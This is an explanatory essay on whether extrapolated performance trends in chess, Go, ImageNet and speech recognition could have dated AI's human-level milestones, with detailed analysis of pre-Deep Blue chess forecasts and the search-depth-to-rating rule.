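# Could performance trends have dated AI's arrival at human level? Chess, Go, ImageNet and speech recognition

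## How can a performance trend date a human-level milestone?

A performance trend is a series of scores that successive machines achieved on the same test. If people have taken the test too, a forecaster can draw a line through the machine scores, extend it to the human score and read off a date. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) kept such series for years for chess, the board game Go, photograph classification and speech transcription. Machines have since matched some human standard in all four fields, so forecasters can check how close an extended line would have come to the actual date.

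In each field, observers commonly date AI's arrival at human level to a public event. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in 2016. In 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0 (Wu, *Google Brain Artificial Neural Networks*). For images the usual date is February 2015, when *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* claimed the first published machine result better than a human score on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For speech it is October 2016, when *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) claimed parity with professional transcribers on recorded telephone calls.

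### The four scales

Chess players carry an Elo rating, named after Arpad Elo, the physicist who devised the system. Only differences between ratings have a meaning. Let d be a player's rating minus the opponent's, and count a win as 1 and a draw as one half. The player's expected score per game is then

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5. In the official table of the world chess federation, FIDE (2023), a player rated 100 points above the opponent has an expected score of 0.64, and one rated 200 points above has 0.76. The formula is a good approximation. Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, compared it with about 2.1 million games and found that White does better than predicted, by the equivalent of 35 points, and that players facing much stronger opponents also do somewhat better than predicted.

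A machine is harder to place on this scale than a person, because it has to play rated people. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* counts only a few hundred human–machine games under tournament conditions in forty years, and at most a dozen for any major version of a program. Twelve games give an imprecise rating. If two equal players play twelve games without a draw, the standard error of the average score is 0.5/√12, or 0.14, which corresponds to about 100 rating points on the Elo curve. Draws reduce this error somewhat.

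Go has an older scale, on which learners start at around 30 kyu and count down to 1 kyu, and stronger amateurs count up from 1 dan to 7 dan. Professionals have a separate ladder from 1 dan to 9 dan. One amateur grade is worth roughly one handicap stone, a free move at the start of the game, while the whole professional ladder spans only two or three stones. A one-grade rise on a trend line therefore represents a smaller gain in strength among professionals than among amateurs. Grades also differ between countries and between online servers. Computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* treats nearly all of them alike, and lists this among the weaknesses of its data.

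Images and speech have error rates, where lower is better. In the ImageNet competition a system makes five guesses at the label of each photograph, and its top-5 error is the share of photographs for which none of the five is correct. Speech researchers use the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of wrong words in the transcript, D the number of missing words, I the number of added words and N the number of words spoken. If a transcript of a 100-word passage has three wrong words, two missing words and one added word, its WER is 6%.

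### From a trend to a date

Before doing any arithmetic the forecaster has to choose a metric, a window of past years, a shape for the curve and a human baseline, H. Suppose that the latest score is P0, at date t0, and that the metric has been rising by r a year. On a straight line the score at a later date t is P0 + r(t − t0). Setting this equal to H gives the crossing date, the date on which the best machine score reaches the human baseline:

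t* = t0 + (H − P0)/r

A straight line is a natural first guess for Elo ratings, which have no obvious upper limit in the range that matters. It suits error rates poorly, since they cannot fall below zero. For these the usual assumption is that the error falls by a constant proportion, so that it equals P0·e^(−r(t − t0)), where r is now the proportional rate of decline. Setting that equal to H and taking logarithms gives

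t* = t0 + ln(P0/H)/r

The forecast date can depend more on the choice of curve than on anything else. Suppose a system's error was 25.7% last year and is 20% now, and the human baseline is 5%. If the error keeps falling by the same proportion each year (r = 0.25), it will reach the baseline in about five and a half years. A straight line through the same two points reaches the baseline in a little over two and a half years, and reaches zero error within another year.

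The data also don't determine which period to use when measuring a trend. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a guide from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes one workable method. The group treats trends as linear or exponential unless they are clearly something else, and takes the average rate between the first and last points of a chosen period. It generally accepts that a faster phase has begun only after two unusually quick steps in a row. The researcher judges where the period starts.

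A hypothetical chess program illustrates how much depends on such judgments. Its rating was 2,000 ten years ago, 2,300 five years ago and 2,400 today, and the human baseline is 2,800.

| What the forecaster assumes | Gain per year | Years to the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year window, figures as given | 40 | 10 |
| Ten-year window, baseline really 2,900 | 40 | 12.5 |
| Ten-year window, today's rating really 2,500 | 50 | 6 |
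| Ten-year window, today's rating really 2,300 | 30 | 16.7 |
| Last five years only | 20 | 20 |
| Last five years only, baseline really 2,900 | 20 | 25 |

A mistake in the baseline shifts the date by the size of the mistake divided by the slope. A mistake of 100 points shifts the date by two and a half years when the program gains 40 points a year, five years when it gains 20, and twenty years when it gains 5. Flat trends therefore give poor dates, even when the data fit them closely. The same rule applies to error rates, using the slope at the crossing point. In the image example, the error rate falls by about 1.25 percentage points a year near 5%, so a baseline of 4% instead of 5% delays the crossing by most of a year.

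An error in the latest rating shifts the estimated date more than an equal error in the baseline, because it changes both the starting point and the slope. The 100-point errors in the table are no larger than the standard error of a twelve-game sample, yet they produce estimates from 6 years to almost 17. The range extends further on the late side than the early side because the estimate divides by an uncertain slope, and it has no late end if the evidence cannot rule out a slope of zero. Uncertainty about the slope also matters more the further the machine still has to go, whereas an error in the baseline shifts the date by the same amount at any distance.

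Extrapolating a trend to date a milestone assumes that progress continues at roughly its old rate. A discontinuity is a jump that breaks the trend. AI Impacts measures its size in years, by dividing the improvement by the previous yearly rate and subtracting the years that actually passed. In its example, a metric that stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year reaches 800 five years later. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical cases, classes jumps of 10 to 100 years as "moderate" and larger ones as "large", and reserves "robust" for clear departures from a well-formed trend.

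The collection covers 38 technological trends, and 20 of them contain at least one jump of ten years or more. That share probably overstates how common such jumps are, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them. They found no such jump in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018, and none in image recognition at AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. Even so, an eight-year jump would fall below the threshold and could still make a predicted date wrong by as much as eight years. The measure also subtracts elapsed time, so it does not count a sudden recovery after a long stall, even though a forecast based on progress during the stall would have been badly wrong.

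### What the line has to reach

"Human level" can mean the level of an average person, an expert or the world champion, and these levels are often far apart. In chess, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner's rating at about 800, an average player's at 1,500 and the highest human rating ever at 2,882. A program gaining 40 points a year would need about 35 years to get from the average player's rating to that record. AI Impacts estimates that chess programs actually took about 49 years to go from beginner level to surpassing the best human. Progress was faster in other fields. AI Impacts (2020) gives about twenty years from beginner to high professional level in the video game StarCraft, and three years from untrained to trained human level in ImageNet classification.

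The milestone events do not all refer to the same human level. In chess and Go, the famous matches were against champions. Labelling photographs and transcribing telephone calls have no champions, so the baseline depends on whom the researchers recruited and how well those people prepared. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) gives a top-5 error of 5.1% for one trained annotator and 12.0% for another. Either figure could serve as H, and they imply quite different dates.

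Even once human level is defined, a milestone event can fall years before or after the date when the performance trend crosses that level. A match is a small sample, and by the Elo formula a player rated 100 points below the opponent still wins a six-game match about one time in eight if no game is drawn. Deep Blue won its match in 1997, but AI Impacts dates the crossing in ratings to 2006, when the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list rated the program Rybka at 2,902, above the best human rating of 2,851. That date is also uncertain because, as Regan points out, games between computers do not connect to the human rating system.

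Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, raises a similar reservation about the 2017 match, then addresses it by comparing two versions of AlphaGo. A version published that October beat the May version in 89 games out of 100, an advantage of about 350 Elo points. If the May version was good enough to win more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the later one should have beaten him more than half the time. This assumes that strength against another program carries over to strength against a person, but the margin is wide enough to make 2017 a reasonable date for the crossing.

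In images and speech, the event to be dated is a claim that machines have reached human level, and that claim is only as reliable as the measurement of human performance it uses. Five months after the Microsoft paper, *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) reported a new measurement of human transcribers and described parity on the same set of calls as "not achieved yet".

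### Forecasts and backtests

One kind of evidence on whether anyone could have predicted the year of a human-level milestone is a contemporaneous forecast, meaning a prediction recorded before the outcome. It shows what an informed person was willing to predict while metrics and methods were still uncertain. It is weaker evidence about the trend, because the forecaster may have relied on other knowledge or ignored the data. Around 1990, two groups of chess-machine builders came to opposite conclusions. One group, in a passage that Regan quotes, held that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not bring championship play "in any foreseeable time". The other projected a rating of 3,400, far above that of any human.

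An expectation counts as a forecast only if it appears in a document from before the event. Later recollections of what people expected don't count, even in a scientific paper. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described AlphaGo's first win over a professional as a feat "previously thought to be at least a decade away", but that description was written after the win.

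A backtest is a calculation made afterwards, using only the data available at some earlier date. It can show what year a given rule would have predicted, but not whether anyone would have chosen that rule at the time. As the table above suggests, an analyst who knows the answer can usually find a time window and a curve that lead to it, so a backtest is credible only when similar windows and curves give similar dates.

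As with the scores, a backtest should use only human baselines that were available at the forecast date. The 5.1% figure for ImageNet appeared in September 2014, five months before the claim that a machine had beaten it, and Xiong and colleagues measured their transcribers' error rate for the same paper that announced parity in speech recognition. Someone extending the ImageNet error rates in 2012 had a P0 and some idea of r but would have had to guess the human baseline, H.

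To judge fairly whether a milestone was foreseeable, we therefore need to establish for every field what date the evidence of the time supported, how wide a range around that date was justified, and what then happened, both to the scores and in public. The width of the range matters as much as the central date. The invented chess program above could cross the baseline in anywhere from 6 to 25 years, depending on defensible choices. A forecaster who gave that whole range would very likely be right, but would not have identified the year.

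## What did chess ratings predict before Deep Blue?

Chess has the longest record of machine ratings of the four fields. Before Deep Blue won in 1997, at least two people extrapolated those ratings to estimate when a machine would reach the world champion's level. David Levy, a Scottish international master who helped run the computer-chess championships, did this in 1986 and got 1994. The inventor Ray Kurzweil did it a little later and got 1998.

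Levy used the performance ratings of programs from 1967 to 1985. His result reappeared in *How Computers Play Chess*, which he published with Monty Newborn in 1991. A reader summarised it in *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), a discussion on an internet chess forum, but gave neither the yearly gain nor the rating Levy assumed for the champion. Other figures from the time help to narrow these down. In *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) dated the levels that programs had reached before their own machine, Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue.

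| Year | Program | Rating reached | Gain per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | MacHack-6 | about 1,500 (average tournament player) | – |
| 1979 | Northwestern University's program | 2,000 | 38 |
| 1983 | Belle | 2,200 | 50 |
| 1990 | Deep Thought | 2,552 | 50 |

Programs gained an average of 41 points a year between 1966 and 1983. To get from Belle's 2,200 to 2,800 by 1994, they would have had to gain 55 a year, or 64 a year to reach 2,900. Levy therefore either gave more weight to recent years or started from higher ratings. The second is quite possible, because a performance rating covers only a particular set of games and can differ from the official rating. For example, Deep Thought's official rating, which covered all its rated games, was 2,552, while its performance rating since August 1988 exceeded 2,600.

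Kurzweil made his forecast in *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, which he wrote between 1986 and 1989, and assumed a gain of about 45 points a year. He repeated that rate in a September 1992 magazine column, *A Formula for Intelligence* (Kurzweil, 1992), where he put the best programs at about 2,600 and the world champion at 2,800. He wrote that computers would overtake all human players within a few years. He did not calculate a date in the column, but at 45 points a year, closing the 200-point gap would take 4.4 years, until early 1997, a few months before the match.

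Kurzweil's rate fits the other evidence. Programs gained an average of 44 points a year from MacHack-6 to Deep Thought. In *ROBOT*, Moravec (1998) shows programs rising from 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, about 46 points a year, though he published that graph after the match. Kurzweil also offered a reason for the straight line. Looking one ply further ahead takes about eight times as much computation, so computers whose power grows exponentially should add plies at a steady pace.

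### Two rating scales

The near-perfect date from the 1992 column was partly luck, because its two ratings probably came from different scales. The US Chess Federation and FIDE both used Elo's system, but each calculated ratings from its own games. Only differences between ratings have meaning in that system, so the same number could represent different strengths on the two lists. In *Oral History of David Levy* (Newborn, 2006), an interview recorded in 2005, Levy said American ratings were about 150 points higher than FIDE's.

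Deep Thought's ratings were on the American scale. Kurzweil's 2,600 looks like one of them, but his 2,800 was roughly Kasparov's international rating. If so, the gap between machine and Kasparov in 1992 was nearer 350 points than 200, and the date when the trend reaches Kasparov's rating moves from early 1997 to the middle of 2000. Hsu and colleagues, who compared their machines with Kasparov directly, implied that his record rating was about 2,900, presumably on the American scale.

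The table shows what a forecaster in mid-1990 would have predicted by extrapolating these figures in a straight line. Dates are in decimal years, so the forecast starts at 1990.5 and the May 1997 match falls at 1997.4.

| Machine rating | Champion's rating | 40 points a year | 45 points a year | 50 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,600 (US performance) | 2,800 (international) | 1995.5 | 1994.9 | 1994.5 |
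| 2,552 (US official) | 2,800 (international) | 1996.7 | 1996.0 | 1995.5 |
| 2,600 (US performance) | 2,900 (US) | 1998.0 | 1997.2 | 1996.5 |
| 2,552 (US official) | 2,900 (US) | 1999.2 | 1998.2 | 1997.5 |
| 2,400 (US official, converted) | 2,800 (international) | 2000.5 | 1999.4 | 1998.5 |

At the same rate of 45 points a year, the predicted date is about 1995 with one pair of ratings and about 1998 with another. The first two rows compare an American rating with an international one, and all their dates fall before the match. The other three rows compare ratings on the same scale, and their dates range from mid-1996 to mid-2000. A careful forecaster in 1990 could therefore have predicted the late 1990s, give or take about two years, but did not have the data to single out 1997.

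Earlier data lead to similar dates. In 1979 an analyst could have drawn a line from MacHack-6 to the Northwestern program, rising 38 points a year and reaching 2,900 in 2002. In 1983 a line from MacHack-6 to Belle would have reached 2,900 in 2000. Kasparov had not yet set his record, so a forecaster then might well have chosen a lower baseline. With a baseline of 2,800, the first line gives 2000 and the second gives 1997 or 1998. These backtests are encouraging because the dates vary so little, but each rests on only two points, and Hsu and colleagues chose the levels in 1990 to illustrate steady progress.

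They also assume that the analyst knew how strong the latest program was, which was far from clear in the late 1970s. In August 1978 Levy beat the Northwestern program, by then called Chess 4.7, by 3½ points to 1½. On the Elo curve that score corresponds to a difference of about 150 points. Levy put his own American rating at about 2,510, which would place the program at about 2,360. When asked in 2005, he thought it had been at least 200 points weaker than he was, then agreed with Newborn's suggestion of "approximately 2000". An analyst who relied on the match score would have calculated a gain of 72 points a year since 1966 and predicted the champion's defeat in 1986. Relying on those five games, in one of which Levy had deliberately taken risks, could shift the forecast by sixteen years.

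Steven Edwards, a contributor to the internet discussion, bet $50 in 1985 that a program would reach an American rating of 2,400 by the end of 1990. The line through MacHack-6 and Belle reaches that rating in about 1988, so his deadline left some room for delay. He won with about a year to spare, when a machine called Hitech passed 2,400. He then bet his winnings that a program would reach world-champion status, by rating or in a match, before the end of 1995. That deadline was well before the date implied by the line, and he lost.

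### Forecasts made without a trend line

Most people who gave a date did not derive it from ratings, and in the early years nobody could have. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years "unless the rules bar it from competition". It took 39 years, as *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* (Sullivan, 1997) points out. They had no series of scores to extend, because the first program able to play a complete game dates from the same year as their prediction, according to Tony Marsland's short history in a collection with a preface by Thompson (1990). *Computer Chess* (López-Ortiz, 1993) reports that the first human to lose to a program, also in 1958, was a secretary who had learnt the rules an hour earlier. If Moravec's figure of 800 for 1956 is about right, programs had some 2,000 points to gain,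 so Simon and Newell's date required 200 points a year, more than four times what programs went on to achieve.

Some strong chess players made the opposite mistake and underestimated computers. Winter's *Chess and Computers* collects several of their statements. On Moscow television in 1963, the grandmaster Yuri Averbakh predicted that a machine would be able to compete with masters and even grandmasters in about 35 years, or around 1998. His colleague Vasily Smyslov, a former world champion, said that a machine could not play better than a man. In a book published the same year, I. A. Horowitz and P. L. Rothenberg expected humans to keep the title "for centuries to come", unless someone built a fantastically fast computer. Averbakh's estimate was the closest, but it was still about ten years later than the first computer win over a grandmaster.

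Levy had entered the argument in August 1968, at a party during a conference in Edinburgh. John McCarthy, a leading AI researcher, lost a game of chess to him and said that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy, then Scottish champion, offered to bet £500 that none would (Levy and Newborn, 1982, *The Levy Bet*). McCarthy and their host, Donald Michie, each took half of the bet. The £500 was more than half of Levy's yearly salary. Two more researchers joined later and Michie doubled his share, which brought the total to £1,250.

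Levy won that bet with the 1978 match. He made another in 1979, this time for five years, and won it by beating the reigning computer champion, Cray Blitz. In December 1989 he lost all four games of a match against Deep Thought, as he had predicted he would.

Ratings explain both Levy's wins and his loss. In 1968 the best program was rated around 1,500, so McCarthy needed programs to gain about 100 points a year to reach Levy's level in time. They gained about 40 a year. At that rate from 1979 onward, they would have reached Levy's rating of 2,510 in 1992, about three years after Deep Thought beat him. Neither side could have calculated this in 1968, because a rate of progress requires at least two measurements and MacHack-6 had only just provided the first useful one. Levy relied on his knowledge of chess and on an easy win over an older program a few weeks before.

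Garry Kasparov had far more data to go by when someone asked him at a press conference in January 1988 whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000. He answered "No way". Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen ten months later. The line through the ratings of MacHack-6 and Belle, which anyone could have drawn by the time of the press conference, reached 2,552 in 1991 or 1992. Hsu and colleagues place that rating in the lower half of the grandmaster range. A machine can win a single game well before its rating equals its opponent's.

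In a 1989 interview that Winter translates, Kasparov nevertheless called the idea of a computer champion "ridiculous". He said a program would never surpass human intelligence, because human intelligence included intuition and imagination. By 1990 he had retreated a little, telling the Deep Thought team that a machine examining a billion positions a second might beat most grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" He expected the very best players to prepare for a machine's particular weaknesses. This was a better argument than the one from imagination, because Levy had already won matches this way.

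### The Edmonton survey

The fullest record of expert opinion comes from the world computer-chess championship in Edmonton in May 1989. Levy and Newborn's book lists the answers of 43 computer scientists and strong players there about when a program would be able to defeat the human world champion. The mean of the answers that named a year was 2005, which excludes at least one answer of "never", from David Cahlander. Jay Whitley, a reader who summarised the chapter in 1993, wrote that the median looked like 2000.

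The respondents' median forecast was fairly accurate, about three years late. Levy's too-early forecast was off by the same amount. The mean was eight years late because a minority expected a very long wait. Individual answers varied widely. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had designed Deep Thought's chip, said 1994, and the chess player Larry Kaufman said 1995. Robert Hyatt, who led the work on Cray Blitz, said 2000, and Levy's answer was 2014.

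Outside the survey, forecasts around 1990 were mostly that a computer would soon beat the best human players. Marsland and Jonathan Schaeffer, who edited the collection with Thompson's preface, wrote that it might still take "a few years" to defeat Kasparov. The computer magazine Compute! (1990) reported a prediction by Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, that a computer would be world champion within four years. The Deep Thought team thought their next machine might do it as soon as 1992.

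Three years later, when Whitley put the same question to the chess forum, confidence had fallen. Seven people, including Hyatt, made predictions for a match win or champion-level play. Their answers were 1994, 1996, 2003, 2008, 2010–2020, 2020 and never. The median was 2008, although the match was only four years away when Whitley asked. Seven forum volunteers are not a representative sample, but their dates were generally later than the Edmonton experts' dates, even though ratings had kept rising.

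Some of the disagreement was about what the question meant. One participant expected a program to beat the champion in a single game in 1996 and in a match in 2020. Hyatt recalled that the respondents in Edmonton had understood the question to mean a match. The participant who said "never" gave that answer because he doubted that a champion who had once lost a game would agree to a match. Another replied, in effect, that enough money would settle that. Ratings trends cannot be used to predict when a champion and a sponsor will agree to a match.

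### What the late forecasts assumed

Each of these predicted dates implies a yearly rating gain, found by dividing the remaining gap by the number of years between the prediction and that date. For 1989, the table uses a gap of 350 points, roughly the difference between Deep Thought's official rating and Kasparov's record rating on the American scale. For 1993, it uses Hyatt's estimate that Kasparov was no more than 200 to 300 points above the best machines.

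| Forecast | Date given | Points a year assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Hsu, 1989 | 1994 | 70 |
| Kaufman, 1989 | 1995 | 58 |
| Edmonton median, and Hyatt, 1989 | 2000 | 32 |
| Edmonton mean, 1989 | 2005 | 22 |
| Levy, 1989 | 2014 | 14 |
| Hyatt, 1993 | 2010–2020 | 7–18 |
| López-Ortiz, 1993 | 2022 | 7–10 |

Programs had been gaining about 45 rating points a year. The late dates some people gave therefore implied that progress would slow sharply just below the champion's level. Hsu expected progress to speed up because he was designing much faster hardware.

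Levy's answer is the most surprising, because it was twenty years later than the date his own line implied. He gave no explanation in the list, but his other work suggests one. Against computers, he avoided short-term tactics and made moves whose purpose lay further ahead than the program could search. This worked in 1978 and again against Cray Blitz. In "How Will Chess Programs Beat Kasparov?", his chapter in the Marsland and Schaeffer collection, he advocated building more chess knowledge into programs, which the editors thought important but difficult. If champions could always exploit a program's lack of understanding, rating points it gained by calculation against weaker opponents would count for little against Kasparov. Levy's method failed seven months after the survey. He got a very good position in the first game against Deep Thought but lost because, he said later, the program "could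 just see too much".

In March 1993 Hyatt moved his date from 2000 to 2010–2020, and in the discussion with Phelps and Whitley he described the positions that had changed his mind. One involved an isolated passed pawn, which no enemy pawn can stop and no friendly pawn can protect. Such a pawn may win the game or be lost, depending on how quickly each side can bring pieces to it. Hyatt could usually tell which would happen, but his program could not search deeply enough to find out. Two weeks earlier it had created one from a solid position, become tied up in defending it and been lucky to draw. Another program, which gave a bonus for rooks on the seventh rank because they are often strong there, kept a rook on that rank when it had nothing to attack and was needed elsewhere.

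From such cases he concluded that search was already adequate and that programs lacked knowledge. He thought general rules would take them past masters and perhaps international masters, but not past Kasparov unless they could crush him tactically. Hyatt allowed that Deep Blue's tactics might be nearly overwhelming if it really searched 14 plies deep, but he doubted that it did.

His observations were accurate, and few people knew more about the subject, but he could not tell from them how many rating points programs lost through these weaknesses, or how soon deeper search would make up for them. Programs had misjudged passed pawns throughout their rise from 1,500 to 2,500. He could have made a better forecast from his own estimate of the gap. At 45 points a year, programs would make up 200 to 300 points between the middle of 1997 and the end of 1999.

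There were good reasons to expect a slowdown. No machine had yet played at the champion's level, so forecasters had to extrapolate the trend over the last few hundred rating points. A champion can also study one opponent for months, which the average tournament player cannot do. Both Levy and Hyatt had watched strong programs make mistakes that no good human player would make. But they expected too large a slowdown. For forecasts of 2014 or 2020 to be right, progress had to fall at once to less than half its former rate and stay there for decades.

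Alejandro López-Ortiz, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, also reached a late date, but he based it on the record of earlier predictions. His 1993 article recounts that experts in 1958, around 1968 and around 1978 each promised a computer champion within ten years, and that Deep Thought's builders then promised one within three. López-Ortiz allowed 70 years from the first such promise and arrived at 2022, provided that human players did not improve much in the meantime.

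The rating gap between chess programs and the best human players shrank from about 2,000 points in the late 1950s to 900 in 1979 and 350 in 1990, while forecasts kept failing. A record of failed forecasts is a good reason to distrust the next one, but it does not show how large the gap is or whether it is narrowing.

After the 1997 match, López-Ortiz gave two reasons for his mistake. He had overrated the best human players, whose games contained more simple errors than he had thought, as computer checks showed. He had also not expected the builders to try so much harder as they neared the goal. A rating line already allows for grandmasters' errors in the human baseline, because it is based on how often they lose, not on how well they appear to play.

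In the same article, López-Ortiz made a shorter-term forecast that proved much more accurate. He expected Deep Thought's successor to play at the level of the world's top three players by 1998. In the year of the match, Levy (1997) reviewed two decades of predictions and compared them with two extrapolations, one based on the number of positions a machine examined per second and the other on the yearly gain in playing strength. He then asked whether Deep Blue was stronger than Kasparov, but concluded only that it was among the world's top four players.

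## Did search speed predict chess strength better than the calendar?

A forecaster can also predict a chess machine's rating from its search speed, the number of positions it examines each second. If a given increase in speed reliably adds a given number of rating points, designers can estimate their next machine's strength before they build it. To turn that estimate into a date, they must also predict when the faster hardware will be ready. The Deep Thought team made both predictions in 1990.

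### Two hundred points per ply

Evidence linking speed to strength came from Belle, the chess machine that Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built at Bell Laboratories. In an experiment published in 1982, Thompson had Belle play itself, with one side searching a ply deeper. He ran 20 games for each pair of neighbouring depths from 3 to 8 plies and converted the scores into Elo rating differences. The deeper side was stronger by an average of 246 points, according to *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000). A year later Condon and Thompson played every depth from 4 to 9 plies against every other, again with 20 games per pair, and found an average gain of 217 points per ply. Chess programmers took from this work the rule that each extra ply adds about 200 points.

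Twenty games give only a rough estimate of a rating difference. For players 200 points apart, the standard error is about 90 points if no game is drawn. But games against people fitted the rule too. Hsu, Campbell and Hoane (1995) recalled in *Deep Blue System Overview* that in the mid-1970s the Northwestern University program was more than 200 points stronger on a supercomputer than on its usual machine, which was ten times slower. The rule gives about 260 points for a tenfold increase in speed.

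To apply the rule, a forecaster needs to know how much computation each extra ply requires. A player has about 38 legal moves in a typical position, so without pruning, searching one ply deeper multiplies the number of positions by about 38. Alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that cannot affect the final choice, cuts this to about six. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, explains the method with a move that leaves the queen unprotected. To reject the move, the program needs to find only one good reply, such as capturing the queen, and can ignore the other 37. It must still check all its own answers to the capture, in case one makes up for the loss.

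With the best moves examined first, the search therefore alternates between levels where it tries every move and levels where it tries only one. Two plies together multiply the work by 38, and a single ply multiplies it by √38, or about 6.2. If a machine rated R0 becomes k times faster, its predicted rating is

R = R0 + 200 × ln(k)/ln(6)

Each doubling of speed adds about 77 points.

### The forecast of October 1990

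Deep Thought examined 750,000 positions a second. In *Scientific American*, Hsu and colleagues described a planned successor that would examine more than a billion, about 1,300 times as many. That increase was worth four plies, or 800 rating points. Adding it to Deep Thought's performance rating of about 2,600 gave 3,400, which was 500 points above Kasparov's record, provided that the relation between speed and strength held. They expected speed alone to produce "a serious challenge" to the champion, and thought the machine would win with other planned improvements, "perhaps as soon as 1992".

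The French edition printed a comment by Pierre Nolot, which Alliot (1990) translated for an internet chess forum in *Feng's (Deep Thought) article in Scientific American (long)*. Nolot found it inconsistent that the builders of a machine rated 3,400 wrote only of threatening Kasparov, whom he put at 2,800, when it would beat him by about 24 points to 1 in a 25-game match. His arithmetic is about right, since a 600-point lead gives an expected score of 97% under the Elo formula. Nolot believed that Deep Thought had no grasp of strategy and that Kasparov should worry more about two human rivals.

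Feng-hsiung Hsu replied on the forum two days after Alliot's post. He wrote that the 3,400 figure was "just calculated from simple minded extrapolation" and that the English article made the team's reservations fairly obvious. The builders therefore did not fully believe their own figure, but they did not say how far they discounted it.

They had reason to be cautious, because in October 1989 an experimental version of Deep Thought, searching more than two million positions a second, had lost both games of a short match against Kasparov. In their 1995 paper, the team took the rating gap of about 350 points and added 200 because Kasparov had studied the machine's earlier games. They estimated that closing this 550-point gap would take three more plies, or at least 150 million positions a second. This forecast was much better than the one in *Scientific American*, as Deep Blue won two years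 later searching about 200 million positions a second. But the extra 200 points were only a guess, and without them the same calculation gives about 16 million.

### Testing the rule on Deep Blue

In 1997 Deep Blue searched about 267 times as fast as Deep Thought, a gain of 3.1 plies. From a starting rating of 2,600, the rule gives about 3,220. The table compares this rating with the original forecast and with a calendar forecast that adds 45 points a year from mid-1990. The expected scores are calculated against an opponent rated 2,900, roughly Kasparov's record rating on the American scale.

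| Basis | Rating in May 1997 | Expected score | Points from six games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 points per ply, a billion positions a second | 3,400 | 95% | 5.7 |
| 200 points per ply, 200 million positions a second | 3,220 | 86% | 5.2 |
| 45 points a year | 2,910 | 51% | 3.1 |
| Match result | 2,960 | 58% | 3.5 |

The match score of 58% corresponds to a lead of about 58 rating points. By this measure, the calendar forecast was 50 points too low and the speed rule was about 260 points too high, even when Deep Blue's actual speed was plugged in afterwards.

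Six games reveal very little about a rating. If no game is drawn, one standard error either side of the match score puts Deep Blue anywhere from 84 points below Kasparov to 225 points above him. Draws narrow that range, but it would still be wide. A rating of 3,220 implies an expected score of 86% against Kasparov, and a player with that expected score would win three or fewer of six games only about 4% of the time. The match is therefore fairly strong evidence that 3,220 was too high, but it can't show by how much.

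Two other checks also suggest an overestimate. In one, Regan rated Deep Blue by comparing 205 of its moves in the match with the choices of a much stronger later program. He got 2,850 on the international scale, plus or minus 190 (two standard errors). The predicted 3,220 converts to about 3,070 on that scale, just above his range. Regan warns that his method partly measures how closely a player resembles the judging program.

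The other check starts from Deep Thought 2, an interim machine that searched three to five million positions a second. By 1995 its builders put it about 200 points behind Kasparov. Deep Blue was roughly 50 times faster, which is worth 437 points under the rule, so it should have led Kasparov by 237 points and scored 80%. This prediction is lower than the one from the earlier starting point, but still well above Deep Blue's actual score.

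### Why the rule predicted too much

An extra ply may add less strength to a program that already searches deeply. Ernst Heinz tested this with Fritz 6, a strong commercial program, in seven matches where one copy searched a ply deeper than the other. The first match set 6 plies against 5, and the last set 12 against 11. The copies alternated colours and used the same book of openings. Heinz also played two identical copies against each other to check that the openings did not favour one colour too much.

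He based the number of games on his calculation that detecting a decline would take at least 1,000 per match. Earlier experimenters had often played 20 or fewer. Haworth's *Self-Play* gives the final results, from 3,000 games per match.

| Depths in plies | Gain in rating points | Deeper side won | Drawn | Deeper side lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 159 | 56% | 31% | 13% |
| 7 against 6 | 169 | 55% | 36% | 10% |
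| 8 against 7 | 137 | 49% | 40% | 11% |
| 9 against 8 | 134 | 48% | 41% | 11% |
| 10 against 9 | 115 | 42% | 48% | 10% |
| 11 against 10 | 92 | 37% | 51% | 12% |
| 12 against 11 | 84 | 35% | 53% | 12% |

The deeper copy won less often as depth increased, almost entirely because more games ended in draws. Haworth recalculated the statistics and found stronger evidence for a decline than Heinz had claimed.

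Deep Blue normally searched about 12 plies, not counting the lines it followed further. The last three steps in the table add up to 291 points, compared with 600 under the rule. Adding 291 to Deep Thought's 2,600 gives 2,891, close to Kasparov's rating. The agreement is suggestive, but Fritz was a different program and its depths may not be equivalent to Deep Blue's.

Nobody could have used Heinz's figures before 1997, and the evidence available then was mixed. Belle's gains from deeper search had shrunk beyond 8 plies. But Hitech and Deep Thought later played better against people than Belle's curve implied for their speed, which gave the builders a good reason to discount the decline. In 1997, the year of the match, *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues) reported that several experiments still showed a steady benefit. A program searching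 one ply deeper scored roughly 80% against its shallower copy, which corresponds to about 240 rating points. In Othello and checkers, the benefit clearly fell with depth.

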